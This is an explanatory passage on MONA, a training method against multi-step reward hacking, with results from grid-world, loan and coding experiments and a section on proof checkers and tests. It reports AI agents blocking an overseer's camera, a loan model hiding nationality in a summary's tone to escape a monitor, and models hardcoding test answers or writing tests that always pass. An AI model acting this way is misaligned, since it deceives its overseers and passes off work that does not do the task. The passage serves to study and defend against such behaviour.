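Even a well-assisted overseer may miss a plan whose steps all look harmless. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for that case. They distinguish *single-step reward hacking*, where one bad action earns a high score, from *multi-step reward hacking*, which requires at least two steps. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking and leaves single-step hacking to other methods.

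A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

In the grid world with the camera, the agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. If the intended solution takes 10 moves, it earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in a second box takes 25 moves, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, so an agent that adds up rewards will block the camera. For a MONA agent, the move that blocks the camera earns −0.01 plus the overseer's rating of that move. The second box counts only if the overseer considered it when rating the move.

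Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

In a version of the grid world with neural networks, ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath (2026) reports these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using the results released with the original paper.

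To check whether the models in the loan experiment relied on nationality, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, so the monitor's penalty can't have been the main reason for hiding it. The researchers suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality.

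#### What MONA gives up

MONA will almost always score lower than ordinary training, because it doesn't maximise the measured score. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA was right on about 70% of the loans, while the ordinary model was almost always right, but the ordinary model gained the extra 30 points by using nationality, which the designers didn't want. MONA's real disadvantage is that it can also miss good strategies that nobody understands, such as AlphaGo's 37th move.

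How much is lost depends on how the overseer produces the approval, and Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. In the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. The alley with a gate from the earlier example then gets a rating of 0, because the trainer would turn back. The overseer can instead predict what will happen if the agent carries on. The alley then gets a 4, provided the overseer can see that the robot would use the gate. The researchers expect this second option to be the right choice in many cases.

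An overseer could also use a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, in which traders bet on the outcome. But traders in the loan example might notice that the tone of a summary reveals the nationality, and bet that the decision will be correct without explaining why. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

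Planning a few steps ahead as a compromise can also turn out worse than planning only one. Farquhar and colleagues construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a bad outcome later.

#### Objections and a partial replication

A reader of a post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether an agent that operates a computer would learn actions that impress its judges but accomplish nothing. One of the researchers gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but would then approve going back and clicking on "Book", so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The same researcher would let the overseer see the screen that immediately follows each click, which relaxes the rule against judging by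 results by only one step.

Another commenter proposed combining MONA with assisted judging. Two models would argue about which of two next steps is better, and a person would decide. The person would mark down any step they couldn't follow, even if it was correct. This makes the overseer stronger but requires the debaters to be trustworthy.

A deeper objection is that MONA controls only what training rewards. A capable model might still have long-term goals and choose a single action that commits its later selves to them. Farquhar and colleagues credit this objection largely to Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* and accept that they can't rule out this possibility.

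The overseer in the grid world was also unrealistically good, since its approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of attempts.

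This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back. Nobody has yet shown that MONA works over a long task with approval that a person gave, or that a model learned from a person.

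### Replacing judgement with a check

For some tasks, a mechanical check can do the judging. A *proof checker* such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Checking requires no insight, so a proof that no mathematician could understand is no harder to check than a textbook proof of the same length.

A result from November 2026 shows how far this can go. The *determinant* of a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc. Its *permanent* is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, both add up the same n! products and differ only in the signs. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in a few thousand operations. Computer scientists had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable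 shortcut, but none could prove it. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, is an arithmetic counterpart of the belief that P and NP differ.

Human judgement is still needed to get the formal statement right. If someone mistakenly defines a prime number as any odd number, Lean will accept an easy proof that there are infinitely many "primes", but the theorem will prove nothing about actual primes. An agent also needs easier problems to begin with, because a check that only accepts or rejects gives it nothing to learn from until its first success.

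#### Where tests fall short of proofs

Programmers more often use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answers. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only those inputs. One exercise in the MONA experiments was to write a program that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If each side can be any whole number from 1 to 100, there are a million possible inputs, and ten tests cover 0.001% of them. A program could pass by storing the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues saw a model do this with a long list of special cases, though this wasn't the best strategy because they penalised long programs.

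The problem is worse if the agent also writes the tests. It could choose ten triangles that all have two equal sides. Each test would be correct, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them all. The model with ordinary training learned this kind of cheating. Tests that the agent can neither see nor change make both tricks harder, but someone still has to choose inputs that represent the problem.

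Baig and colleagues point out that efforts to automate research have concentrated on areas with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software. Much of safety research lacks such measures. For example, a forecast of the risks from AI systems that don't exist yet can't be compared with a right answer. There is also no check for whether a novel is good, and often none for advice until the person has acted on it. Many everyday tasks can be checked only in part. A scanner can confirm that a parcel reached the right door, and a sensor can record whether the robot dropped it, but neither can detect whether the customer would have preferred a later delivery to being woken at six in the morning. Mathematics can also be checked only in part, since a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving.
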